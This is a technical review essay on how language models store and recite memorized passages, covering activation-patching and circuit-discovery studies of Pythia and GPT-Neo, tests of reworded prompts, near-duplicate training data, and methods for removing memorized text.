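Pythia 6.9B can recite the opening sentence of the first *Harry Potter* book when prompted with "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of". The rest of the sentence gives the couple's address, starting with "number", and ends with "perfectly normal, thank you very much". If the five opening words are a stored key, reading them should put the model in a state that is enough to retrieve the rest. Every token of the continuation, from "number" to the final "much", should then depend on the vectors at those five words. Small rewordings of the prompt should break recall, because the altered string no longer matches the key.

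The internal-state hypothesis makes two separate claims, that the trigger is distributed and that it is abstract. A trigger is distributed if no single position holds the information for the whole passage, so that different continuation tokens depend on different positions, including those of words the model has just generated. It is abstract if the model responds to a feature such as "a character from *Harry Potter*" rather than to the exact token. If the hypothesis is right, some continuation tokens might not depend on the original trigger at all, and a reworded prompt should still elicit the passage as long as it produces the same features.

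Evidence that the trigger is spread over many positions does not show that it is abstract, or vice versa. A model could store exact strings across many positions, or it could keep an abstract summary at a single position.

### Replacing one vector at a time

Huang and colleagues tested the first prediction with activation patching. Suppose the model receives the trigger and the continuation up to "normal,", so the next token should be "thank". The researchers also run the model on a random text from the Pile and save the residual stream at one position and layer, for example the fourth position at layer 9. They then run the model on the *Harry Potter* text again, replacing the vector at the same position and layer with the saved one. The input text stays the same, but the layers above compute their output from the altered vector. If the model no longer predicts "thank", that prediction depended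 on the original vector.

They repeat this with other random texts, at every layer and every position in the trigger. Pythia 160M has 12 layers, so an eight-token trigger gives 96 locations to test for each continuation token.

The meaning of a result depends on the layer at which the vector is overwritten. Overwriting a position's vector at layer 9 does not undo what attention heads in lower layers have already copied from that position. If the prediction changes, layers above 9 must still have been using information from that position.

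### The dependency score

To summarize the tests for one continuation token, Huang and colleagues define $p_l$ as the share of replacements at location $l$ after which the model still outputs the memorized token. In their preprint, the dependency score for the token at step $t$ is $1 - \max_l p_l$, and the number of dependencies is the number of locations where $p_l$ exceeds 0.1. Neither formula fits the definition of $p_l$. The first would give a low score whenever at least one location doesn't matter, which is nearly always the case, and the second would count the locations that don't matter. The accompanying text says that a score of 1 means strong dependence, and that the first continuation token always scores 1. A form consistent with this is

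$$d_t = 1 - \min_{l \in L} p_l, \qquad N_t = \sum_{l \in L} \mathbb{1}\left[\,1 - p_l > 0.1\,\right]$$

where $L$ is the set of locations. The score $d_t$ is the share of replacements that change the token at the most sensitive location, and $N_t$ is the number of locations where more than 10% of replacements change it.

The following invented figures show the calculation for "thank" with only four locations.

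| Location replaced | "Thank" survives ($p_l$) | "Thank" changes ($1 - p_l$) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mrs", layer 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| "Dursley", layer 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| "Dursley", layer 9 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "of", layer 9 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The lowest survival rate is 0.30, so the dependency score is 0.70, and two locations pass the 10% threshold. The printed formulas would give a score of 0, meaning no dependence on the trigger, but also a count of four dependencies.

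The score comes from the single most sensitive location, so it doesn't show how widely the dependence is spread. It also rises slightly by chance when there are many locations to choose from.

### Which tokens depend on the trigger

Huang and colleagues applied the test to 50 planted sequences, some in their original order and some shuffled, in Pythia 160M models that they had trained further from the checkpoint at step 80,000. (The paper gives the planting frequency as one in 10 million examples, probably a slip for one in 10,000, since the additional training covered only about 2 million examples.) They then repeated the test on 50 sequences that the released Pythia 6.9B had memorized from the Pile.

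In both models, only some of the continuation tokens depended on the trigger, and their share fell as generation went on. For those tokens, the dependence often reached into the middle layers. In the 160M model, they still had an average of one dependency at layer 4. Huang and colleagues conclude that no representation of the trigger "causally encodes the entire memorized sequence".

The *Harry Potter* sentence contains both kinds of token. According to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, an undated article in which the researchers explain their study, "thank" depends on the vector at "Dursley" up to layer 9, while "much" depends only on "very" and "thank". According to the description of Huang and colleagues' code, "you" depends only on "thank". This division makes sense because a writer could continue in many ways after "they were perfectly normal," but has little choice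 after "thank you very". A model can therefore produce some of a recited passage by ordinary prediction.

Part of the fall results from how the score is measured. The model computes the first continuation token from the final vector at the trigger's last position, so replacing that vector always changes the output, and the first score is 1 by definition. It computes each later token from a position outside the trigger, so a drop after the first token would occur with almost any text, but the further decline is informative.

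The results are evidence against a key that retrieves the whole passage through the trigger's vectors alone. They are compatible with a more flexible kind of string storage, in which the last few tokens act as a rolling key for the next one. For example, "Thank you very" would retrieve "much". Later tokens would then depend on generated words instead of the original trigger, even though the model had stored only strings. A short rolling key less easily explains "thank", which comes about 15 words after "Dursley" and still depends on it.

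*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a similar result for models that memorized wrong answers mixed into a training set of reasoning problems. The models spread the memorized information over several input tokens and intermediate results instead of using a simple lookup from input to answer, and they still computed the correct answers internally. A wrong answer is much shorter than a passage, so this result supports distributed memory of passages only by analogy.

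### Information held in several places

Replacing one vector at a time can miss information that the model stores in more than one place. Suppose the vectors at "Mrs" and "Dursley" each contain enough to identify the book. Overwriting either one leaves the other intact, so the model still predicts the right word and both locations score zero, even though overwriting them together would stop recall. A low score therefore shows that recall does not depend on any single tested vector, but the token may still depend on the trigger as a whole.

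This problem gets worse as the model writes. By the time it reaches "perfectly", the input contains "Privet Drive", which identifies the book about as well as "Dursley" does. The score covers only positions in the trigger, so the vectors at "Privet Drive" stay intact and can compensate for those the researchers overwrite. The share of dependent tokens could therefore be falling partly because clues accumulate outside the trigger, and the model might still need its memory of the book to produce a token that scores zero.

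Patching all the trigger positions at once would remove the redundancy within the trigger. Accounting for the generated words too would require overwriting groups of positions that contain the same clue, such as all the names. It would also help to know which tokens a model that never saw the passage can predict, since a low score on those tokens needs no special explanation.

The opposite error can also occur, because a vector from random text may disturb the model enough to change a prediction that doesn't depend on any particular fact about the original token. The 10% threshold filters out weak effects of this kind, but not strong ones.

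### What the middle layers do and don't show

Huang and colleagues see recall's apparent dependence on middle layers as evidence of abstraction. A model has combined information from several words by those layers, so its vector at "Dursley" probably includes features such as "*Harry Potter* character" or "married couple". If recall depends on that vector, it may depend on these features.

The trigger may still depend on the word itself. Information about a token's identity can stay in the residual stream for many layers, so an attention head at layer 10 could use the fact that the token is "Dursley" just as well as the fact that it names a *Harry Potter* character. Random replacement text removes both kinds of information, so the experiment can't show which one matters. Layer 4 of 12 and layer 9 of 32 are also early to be called "middle", since both are about a third of the way up or less.

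A more selective replacement could show whether recall depends on the exact name or on features it shares with similar names. Researchers could take the vector for "Weasley", the name of another family in the books, from an otherwise identical sentence and insert it at the position of "Dursley". This would change the identity of the word but keep the features both names share. If the model still recited the passage after a swap in the middle layers, it would be using the shared features, and if recall failed, the exact name would matter even at that depth.

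Satvaty and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence from experiments in which they placed a document before the prefix in models of 7B to 8B parameters. If a general sense of the topic helped trigger recall, a related document should help more than an unrelated one, but the difference shrank as the prefix grew longer. However, the documents came from Wikipedia, medical abstracts and a question-and-answer site, while the prefixes came from general web pages, so even the closest match may have had little to do with the passage.

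### Rewording the opening of *Harry Potter*

Changing a prompt's words while keeping its meaning tests abstraction more directly. Huang and colleagues did this with Pythia 6.9B, using a longer prompt that ended just before "perfectly normal, thank you very much". They list ten altered prompts that still produced these words and three that did not. Some of these prompts are below.

| Change to the prompt | Memorized continuation? |
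|---|---|
| "Mr and Mrs" becomes "Mrs and Mr" | Yes |
| "Privet Drive" becomes "Oak Street" | Yes |
| "Dursley" becomes "Slytherin", and the house number becomes twenty-one | Yes |
| "Mr and Mrs Dursley" becomes "The Dursley family", and "proud to say" becomes "pleased to declare" | Yes |
| "Dursley" becomes "Weasley", "of number four" becomes "residing at four", and "that" disappears | Yes |
| "Dursley" becomes "Weasley" | No |
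| "Dursley" becomes "Kingsley" | No |
| "Proud" becomes "glad" | No |

The model recited the ending from some altered prompts, so the trigger can't be an exact match with the whole prompt. No single name or number is necessary either, since the model recited the ending without "Dursley" in one case and without "Privet Drive" in another.

Neither hypothesis easily explains the failures. Replacing "proud" with "glad" keeps the meaning close and leaves every other word in place, yet the model wrote that the Dursleys were "only too delighted" to have a young man staying with them. When only the surname was changed, to "Weasley", the model wrote that the couple were expecting their first child, but two further changes to that prompt restored the memorized ending. Neither the number of matching tokens nor similarity of meaning predicts which prompts work. The last few words can't be the whole explanation,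 because the failed prompts also end in "to say that they were".

Greedy decoding may make these differences look larger than they are, because it always picks the most likely word. After the prompt with "glad", "perfectly" could have been a close second to "only". Measuring the probability of the memorized ending after each prompt would show whether the change of wording made that ending much less likely or only slightly less likely.

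Huang and colleagues report that related substitutions are more likely to trigger the continuation than random ones, but that similar meaning is neither always sufficient nor strictly necessary. They give no success rates. All ten successful prompts contain "Dursley" or "Privet Drive", and most contain both. Partial matching against stored strings could explain this, if the two names counted for more than the other words. A harder test would use a prompt that describes the same couple and street under entirely different names.

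The D.C. Brief sign-up box looks like the opposite case, because Stoehr and colleagues stopped GPT-Neo 125M from recalling it by replacing a single "email". But the two models differ greatly in size, and the opening of *Harry Potter* is among the most widely quoted sentences in recent fiction. Either factor could make recall of the *Harry Potter* opening more robust, so neither example is a good guide to memorized passages in general.

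### Prompts that recover removed passages

Huang and colleagues also used varied prompts to test whether methods for removing memorized text work. They took 90 passages that GPT-Neo 125M could recite, each with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, and applied three methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the continuation less likely. Sparse fine-tuning is the method Stoehr and colleagues used to change only 0.1% of the weights. Neuron pruning switches off 0.1% of the neurons.

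They then tried about 1,000 variations of each prompt. Some shifted the boundaries by adding up to 20 tokens of the continuation to the end of the prompt or by cutting tokens from its start. Others replaced a single word with one of about ten substitutes that ChatGPT suggested for it. The results below give the average number of continuation tokens that the edited model reproduced. For the variations, the average includes only the most successful prompt for each passage.

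| Removal method | Original prompt | Best shifted prompt | Best prompt with a substitute word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The gains range from 7 to 16 tokens, which Huang and colleagues summarize as 10 to 15. For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages the model could recite in full rose from 22% to 56%. Neuron pruning held up better, but the pruned model often fell into repetitive text when given a varied prompt.

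Taking the best of 1,000 attempts is a reasonable way to test whether a passage is still in the model. A model is very unlikely to produce 50 tokens of a court notice by chance, so one success is enough. But the best attempt is a poor measure of how much a trigger can be reworded and still work. If each variation had only a 0.1% chance of working, independently of the others, at least one of 1,000 would work 63% of the time ($1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$). The share of variations that succeed would be a more informative measure.

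The shifted prompts also contain up to 20 tokens of the text that the model should have lost. Some prompts even contain the entire target, such as the "parrot" prompts, in which Cooper and colleagues ask a model to repeat a given text. Copying text from the prompt is not evidence of memorization. Huang and colleagues' prompts reveal much less, because they leave out at least 30 tokens of the continuation, but they still supply clues that the original prompt lacks.

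Some of the successful word substitutions had little to do with meaning. One passage is a computer record containing a long string of hexadecimal digits. After gradient ascent, the original prompt produced a garbled version of the string's remainder, while a prompt with extra digits in two places produced the correct remainder. Another passage is a notice from a California court that begins "NOT TO BE PUBLISHED". Replacing the first three words with "stay" restored the full continuation, although the sentence no longer made sense. These cases show that a model can recall a passage from a damaged prompt, but they provide little evidence about abstract features.

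The recoveries pose a problem for the idea that the original prompt and its variations all lead to a single shared state, because an edit that stopped the model from reciting after that state should have blocked every one of them. The edits may have only prevented the original prompt from reaching the state, while the variations still could. Or each prompt may trigger the passage in a partly different way. Comparing the edited model's internal vectors after a blocked prompt and after a successful one could help decide between these explanations.

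### Near-copies in the training data

A model might still recite a passage when the prompt is reworded because its training data contained similar wordings. Famous sentences appear in parodies, misquotations and translations, and legal notices exist in many slightly different versions. A model that had stored several of these versions as separate strings could recite the passage in response to many prompts without any abstract trigger.

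Near-copies are common in the Pile, the corpus used to train both GPT-Neo and Pythia. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences they examined also had at least one near-copy that differed by no more than four tokens, and 10% had as many near-copies as exact copies. Huang and colleagues used Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, but removing near-identical documents leaves many similar passages inside documents that otherwise differ.

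*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much near-copies contribute to memorization. The researchers trained four models (GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2 1B) on altered copies of made-up 100-token sequences. They tested how easily each model's token probabilities revealed that it had trained on a sequence, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was equivalent to between 0.60 and 0.65 exact copies. With 50 tokens replaced, it was still equivalent to between 0.13 and 0.19.

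They then used GPT-Neo 1.3B to test whether meaning or wording was responsible. A copy with 10 tokens replaced at random was worth 0.54 of an exact copy, and using plausible replacements instead raised this only to 0.65. Full paraphrases by three chat models were worth between 0.13 and 0.34, with higher values for those that shared more word sequences with the original. Even a copy with 15 random replacements, which destroyed its meaning, was worth more than the paraphrases, at 0.43. The researchers conclude that this kind of memory depends mainly on overlapping tokens and that shared meaning probably plays a limited role.

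This is difficult to reconcile with a strongly abstract form of memory, but the two groups studied different stages. Shilov and colleagues varied the training text and measured what the model learned about the original, while Huang and colleagues varied the prompt after training. A model could need overlapping tokens to learn a passage but then recite it in response to a range of prompts. Shilov and colleagues' main measure also detects memorization much weaker than that needed for word-for-word recitation, although they found a similar pattern when they measured approximate recitation. They add that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

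Order also mattered. When the researchers rearranged chunks of a sequence so that 10% of its token pairs changed order, a copy's value fell to about 0.53. Inserting irrelevant tokens lowered the value less. A copy with ten random tokens between 20-token chunks had a value of 0.70, compared with 0.48 when the chunks were scattered separately across the training data. The model can therefore connect pieces of a passage across a gap, which an exact string match or a short rolling key would not allow.

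Near-copies can't explain all of Huang and colleagues' results. The passages they planted in Pythia 160M were new to the model, and every planted copy was identical, so the patching results for that model don't depend on near-copies. The *Harry Potter* prompts and the removal tests used text that the models had learned from the Pile, so near-copies could have affected those results. Giving the 160M model reworded prompts for its planted passages would show how much tolerance for rewording a model develops from identical copies alone.

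Retraining experiments show that a model can recite a sequence with no exact copy in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of 350M to 2.8B parameters and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half each model could complete from the first. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained the models again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers searched the training data for a random handful of these and found near-copies of each. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a sequence, the retrained models still completed about 1% of the sequences, which tended to be simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

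They then built near-copies deliberately. They chose recent texts of about 250 tokens that Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models (0.5B to 9B parameters) were very unlikely to have seen, and fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of each text. Some versions had random tokens inserted every few words. Others had random letters switched between upper and lower case, which changes how the text splits into tokens and can leave almost no tokens in common with the original. In many of these set-ups, the model reproduced the undamaged text with more than 90% similarity, and larger models did so more readily. Where scrambled capitals are enough, the model must have linked the versions through something more general than token identity. That link could be spelling, however, which is much less abstract than the high-level meaning that Huang and colleagues propose.

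## Does starting a memorized passage use the same machinery as continuing it?

To recite one memorized passage, GPT-Neo 125M has to produce "TIME" after "via email from" and then continue the passage for another 49 tokens. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) used Wikipedia text to look for the connections behind each step in the same model. They found a small circuit that controls both steps and an even smaller one that controls continuing but does poorly at starting. They suggest that a compact trigger circuit starts the recall of text stored throughout the network. The asymmetry is real, but it may have little to do with memory, because ordinary grammar could explain much of the difference between the prompts they compared.

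### Where the output leaves the training text

Lasy and colleagues split about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts from the Pile into 50-token prefixes and 50-token continuations, and kept the 4,047 that the model reproduced perfectly. They then shortened each prefix (from its end, judging by their examples) until the output stopped following the training text. They detected this by a sharp drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share, using a threshold of 0.3. They use the term "divergence point" for the position where the output departs from the training text.

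One passage is about Franz Beckert, who competed in the 1936 Summer Olympics. The training text continues with the article's reference section and a category label for people born in 1907. Given the shortened prefix, the model instead writes that Beckert was born in Berlin, and the BLEU score falls to 0.02.

At a divergence point, the memorized token usually still scores close to the top-scoring token. Its score is 1.36 lower on average, a gap that makes the top-scoring token about four times as likely ($e^{1.36} \approx 3.9$).

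### Two sets of paired prompts

The researchers built two sets of prompt pairs from these points. In the decision set, one prompt is the shortened prefix, where the model is about to diverge from the passage. The other is a similar sentence from a passage the model has not memorized, chosen because the model follows it with the token that comes next in the memorized passage. In the continuation set, both prompts are the shortened prefix plus one token. One adds the next token of the training text, and the other adds the token the model would have chosen.

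| Set | Prompt | Model's next token | Next token in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Kim Woon-sung (born) is a South Korean fencer" | "who" | full stop |
| Decision | "Seong Nak-gun (born) is a South Korean sprinter" | full stop | full stop |
| Continuation | "Fazalur Rehman (born) is a Pakistani field" | "hockey" | "hockey" |
| Continuation | "Fazalur Rehman (born) is a Pakistani politician" | "who" | none |

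For the fencer, the question is which connections would have to carry values from the sprinter prompt for the model to write a full stop. For the hockey player, it is which connections would have to carry values from the politician prompt for the model to no longer write "hockey".

### Scoring 32,500 connections

A component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so researchers can alter each term, or connection, separately. GPT-Neo 125M has about 32,500 of these connections. Activation patching would need a separate run of the model to test each one, so the team used a faster approximation.

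The basic version, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on one prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the other, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The product estimates how much the loss would change if this connection alone carried the other prompt's value. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection.

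This estimate fails where the loss is flat near the first prompt but changes further along. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) fixed this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

In this formula, $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, and $m$ is the number of blends, which both studies set to five. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from the basic version, though circuits based on real activation patching were sometimes more faithful.

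The scores only rank the connections. To test a circuit, Lasy and colleagues let its connections carry values from one prompt while all the others carried values from the other. Faithfulness is the share of the possible change that this achieves:

$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here $m$ is the result with the circuit switched over (not the number of blends), $b'$ is the result with nothing switched over, and $b$ is the result with everything switched over. In the decision set, the memorized token's score minus the score of the model's preferred token averages −1.36 on the shortened prefixes and 4.32 on the partner prompts. Switching over the decision circuit raised this difference to 4.1, 96% of the way from the first average to the second. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that reached 85%.

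### A decision circuit and a continuation circuit

The smallest decision circuit has 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, and the smallest continuation circuit has 14, or 0.04%. Randomly chosen circuits had a faithfulness close to zero, so these results depend on which connections are chosen.

Circuit sizes depend heavily on the measure used. The 141 connections change which of two tokens scores higher. Raising the memorized token's score took at least 1,923 connections, and steering the model back to its usual choice took between 1,923 and 5,614. Lasy and colleagues considered circuits this large too noisy to examine further. The continuation circuit also grew, from 14 connections to 78, when they measured the memorized token's score instead of how often it ranked first.

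They then tested each circuit on the other task. On the continuation prompts, the model normally ranks the memorized token first 97% of the time. Switching over the decision circuit's 141 connections lowered this to 13%, the same as switching over the entire model. The rate doesn't reach zero, probably because both versions of some prompts call for the same next token. By this measure, the decision circuit completely controls continuation.

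In the opposite direction, the 14-connection continuation circuit reached a faithfulness of only 0.41 on the decision prompts. The memorized token's score fell from 11.66 to 8.68, and it overtook the competing token only because that token's score fell further.

The researchers conclude that circuits able to start recall can also maintain it, but circuits that only maintain it cannot start it. This difference partly reflects size, since the decision circuit has ten times as many connections as the continuation circuit. Larger continuation circuits did better on the decision prompts, reaching 0.59 with 78 connections and 0.73 with 141. At equal size, the decision circuit still does better, at 1.00 compared with 0.73, but this is better described as a difference of degree.

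A much smaller model shows a cleaner separation. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on interleaved number sequences, each marked with a label. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume that label's sequence. The circuit for predicting the first number after the label had 200 connections, the circuit for the second had 40, and they shared none. Each circuit did badly at the other's task. Using the wrong label spoiled the first prediction but barely affected later ones, because the model could identify the sequence from the numbers just before them.

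The toy model also learned to continue sequences well before it learned to restart them. Daniels and colleagues saw a similar order in checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on a translation task, where the second word of an answer became reliable before the first. Both models were using information in their prompts rather than passages from their training data. The analogy supports the idea that starting and continuing can rely on separate mechanisms. It does not support the claim that a starting circuit also maintains recall, because the toy model's starting circuit could not do so.

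### Blocking and inducing recall in other kinds of text

Lasy and colleagues also tested both circuits, which they had found using Wikipedia passages, on GitHub code, emails from the energy company Enron, and web pages. They used only continuation prompts in these tests, so it is unknown whether models start a memorized passage the same way across these kinds of text. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the memorized token ranked first.

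| | Code | Emails | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the memorized path | 77.6 | 86.4 | 90.5 |
| Prompt off the path | 9.9 | 19.6 | 5.2 |
| Blocking recall, 14 connections | 10.2 | 20.5 | 4.5 |
| Blocking recall, 141 connections | 9.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Inducing recall, 14 connections | 31.5 | 22.8 | 23.8 |
| Inducing recall, 141 connections | 50.0 | 51.5 | 47.4 |

Switching over either circuit blocked recall about as thoroughly as switching over the whole model, but inducing recall was much harder. On web pages, the 14-connection circuit raised the rate from 5.2% to only 23.8%, although the larger decision circuit raised it to 47.4%. The researchers infer that different kinds of text trigger recall through different mechanisms. Head-removal experiments by Chen and colleagues are consistent with this. In OLMo 2 7B, the most important heads for two memorized passages overlapped by 82%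 on average when the passages were the same kind of text, and by 22% when they were different kinds.

A simpler reason to expect the asymmetry is that blocking recall only requires making some other token rank first, which any damage can do, while inducing it requires putting one particular token ahead of about 50,000 others. When the 14-connection circuit blocked recall on web pages, the model switched to the off-path token in only 18% of cases. In more than three quarters of cases, it produced neither that token nor the memorized one. On emails, the decision circuit pushed the memorized token's rate below its rate for prompts that were off the path to begin with. These results look more like disrupted predictions than a switch to the off-path continuation.

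For inducing recall, faithfulness measured how often the model stopped producing the off-path token, whether or not it produced the memorized one instead. A circuit could therefore score close to 1 while restoring the memorized token only half the time.

### A full stop or "who"

Nearly all the examples that Lasy and colleagues print are short biographies of people in sport: a fencer, a weightlifter, a wrestler, and a football referee. Wikipedia has many such articles, and they follow a template. After "is a South Korean fencer", either a full stop or "who" would be grammatical, and the editors' choice between them in the training text was nearly arbitrary.

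This makes it hard to say what the decision circuit does. In the sprinter sentence, the model predicts the full stop without having memorized the passage, so the values copied from that run can carry the prediction of a full stop but not a memory of the fencer's article. The 141 connections may just be the ones the model uses to choose between ending a sentence and adding a relative clause. Running the same prompts through a model that had never seen these articles would settle this. If the same connections flipped "who" to a full stop there, they would not be specific to recall.

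The continuation pairs have a related weakness, because the two prompts differ only in their final token. The model can predict "hockey" after "Pakistani field", or "He" after a full stop in a man's biography, without having memorized the passage. A few connections that carry the identity of the latest token would be enough to switch between the two continuations. This would explain why 14 connections suffice and why the circuit works on code and email, since almost any prediction depends on the latest token. Lasy and colleagues report the sizes of their circuits but not which heads and layers they connect, so readers can't check this from the paper. They were sceptical of such a small circuit and suggest it may be only part of the mechanism.

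Even if the circuits are involved in recall, they should overlap somewhat with those used for ordinary prediction. *Reason to Rote* applied edge attribution patching to models that had memorized wrong answers to reasoning problems. The circuit for solving new problems was often contained within the circuit for producing the memorized answers. Recall in those models built on general machinery, so a recall circuit found by comparing prompts would include many components unrelated to memory.

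### Zeros and averages instead of partner prompts

Both circuits did much worse when the researchers repeated the tests using zeros, or averages over each set of prompts, as the replacement values. The decision circuit had achieved 96% of the possible change with values from the partner prompts, but it achieved about 42% with zeros and about 65% with averages. With the continuation circuit, the model chose the token being measured in at most 0.15% of cases. It chooses that token in 13% of cases even when every connection carries values from the wrong prompt, so these replacements had damaged prediction in general.

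Lasy and colleagues attribute the failures to activations unlike any that normally occur in the model. This is a good explanation for zeros but a less convincing one for averages, which Hanna and colleagues regard as a reasonable substitute that should give similar results.

Other circuits are sensitive to such choices too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-tested a well-known circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence and got systematically lower faithfulness with replacement values from other prompts than with averages. It concludes that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the replacement method. Here, a circuit tested with partner prompts has to carry only the difference between, say, the fencer and the sprinter, because the rest of the sentence is intact in both runs. The experiment can therefore find what makes the model favor one token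 over the other without finding what made either of them likely.

The ranking of connections is also approximate. When *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the basic scores with real patching effects, the scores explained only 27% of the variation and were, on average, about twice as large as the real effects. Averaging the gradients helps, but Lasy and colleagues agree that their circuits should be checked with direct activation patching.

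### A fragile trigger and spread-out storage

The circuits seemed easy to disrupt, whereas Stoehr and colleagues had found memorized paragraphs harder to disturb than others in the same model. To reconcile these findings, Lasy and colleagues propose that a small, easily broken trigger circuit determines when the model uses memorized text, while the text itself is spread through the network and is hard to remove. If so, safeguards might work better by targeting the trigger than by trying to erase the text.

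The two studies tested different things, so their results don't conflict. Stoehr and colleagues replaced single tokens in the prompt or changed weights by fine-tuning, and asked whether memorized text was more robust than other text. Lasy and colleagues changed the model's internal values during a run, and asked whether blocking recall was easier than inducing it. They never measured how easily the same changes disrupt text that the model hasn't memorized. They also say that memorized passages resisted fine-tuning of the top 0.1% of weights, but this was the most effective way to unlearn them.

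Testing at divergence points would make recall look fragile in any case, because a divergence point is defined as a place where a slightly shorter prefix makes recall fail. Stoehr and colleagues instead used full 50-token prefixes, from which the model reproduced the passages with high confidence.

The proposal may still be right, but one of its main findings doesn't fit it well. A circuit that only triggers recall should become unnecessary once the passage is under way, yet switching over the decision circuit also stopped continuation. It looks more like a circuit the model uses at every token. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* proposes a mechanism of this kind for transformers trained on random binary sequences, in which attention heads pass the feed-forward layers a signal that identifies the sequence and doesn't depend on the position in it. Such a signal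 would work for both starting and continuing a passage.

To distinguish triggering recall from storing the passage, researchers could disable the decision circuit on a full prefix, confirm that the passage no longer starts, and then supply its first few words. If the circuit only starts recall, the model should finish the passage. If recall still fails, the circuit is also involved in continuing it. The same intervention should not change the model's output on comparable unmemorized text. In a similar control in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), adjusting ten selected neurons in Qwen2.5-Math 7B disrupted recall of leaked test answers but had no systematic effect on questions that had not leaked.

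### Stopping a passage at its first word

Editing experiments indirectly test the advice to target the trigger. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) suppressed 634 continuations of 20 tokens that OLMo 7B reproduced almost or entirely word for word. For a chosen word of the continuation, they found feed-forward neurons that promote it and changed what those neurons add to the residual stream. They then generated 21 outputs per prompt, some greedy and some sampled, and counted a continuation as recoverable if any output closely matched it.

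Recall doesn't seem to depend on a fragile start, since suppressing the first word usually wasn't enough to prevent it. With at most five changes to neurons, all aimed at the first content word, 64% of the continuations were still recoverable. Aiming the changes at the single position where an edit should work best lowered this to 50%, while aiming them at the rarest word left 81%. Spreading five changes over several positions left 24%, and 20 changes left 2%.

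The model can evidently leave a passage and rejoin it. After edits to the first content word, it reproduced only 31% of the continuations word for word, so in many of the recovered ones it had presumably got a word or two wrong and then returned to the original. GPT-Neo 125M did the same when it wrote "03 in your inbox every week" and continued with the rest of the newsletter form.

These edits changed the output of particular words, mostly in the last eight of the model's layers, and left whatever recognizes the prefix untouched. They therefore count against blocking the first word, but not against disabling a trigger earlier in the model. Five changes also spoiled 19% of the model's correct predictions of the same words in other contexts, and 20 changes spoiled 53%.

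Another method, from *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026), intervenes only when the model's internal state suggests recall. A detector reads the residual stream at one layer and applies a correction when its signal is strong. Zhang, Shang and Li built the detector using the difference between the probability that the model gives each token and the probability from a similar model that had less exposure to the text. The method reduced recitation about as much as strong alternatives did.

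If a passage had one trigger at the start, the positions where the more exposed model has a large advantage might cluster there. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total advantage. In the one case examined in detail, a Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, positions with any advantage came in runs averaging 1.6 tokens. Between these runs, the less exposed model predicted the text at least as well. A model reciting a passage may therefore need its memory at many points to continue correctly, including the first word.

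## How much of a reproduced passage is remembered, and how much is ordinary prediction?

A model can continue a passage by ordinary prediction between the points where it needs its memory of the passage. For example, GPT-Neo 125M hardly needs to have seen the D.C. Brief box to write "time" after "You can unsubscribe at any". Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may memorize only some of a passage's tokens and predict the rest as it would in any text. They have good evidence that models fill in tokens this way, but it doesn't give a single figure for how much of a passage the model remembers. Dentan and colleagues classify whole passages as guessed or recalled, and argue that the model relies on different layers for each group. Other results agree with only part of that argument.

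### Tokens that need no memory

The control model gives the most direct measurement of ordinary prediction, because it never trained on the planted passages. Huang and colleagues examined about 2,000 recited tokens from 120 passages that their treatment model, a Pythia 160M, had learned to recite. Given the same preceding text, the control model predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly.

The share of a reproduced passage that ordinary prediction explains depends on the model and the text. Some of the 120 passages were shuffled, which leaves almost nothing to predict, so the share for ordinary text was probably higher. Larger models also predict better. In the study by Eichin and colleagues, Pythia 1B at step 10,000 already ranked the right token first more than 80% of the time in sequences that the finished model could recite. That was almost twice the rate for the control sequences,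 which the model never learned to recite, so it still got at least 40% of the tokens right in those.

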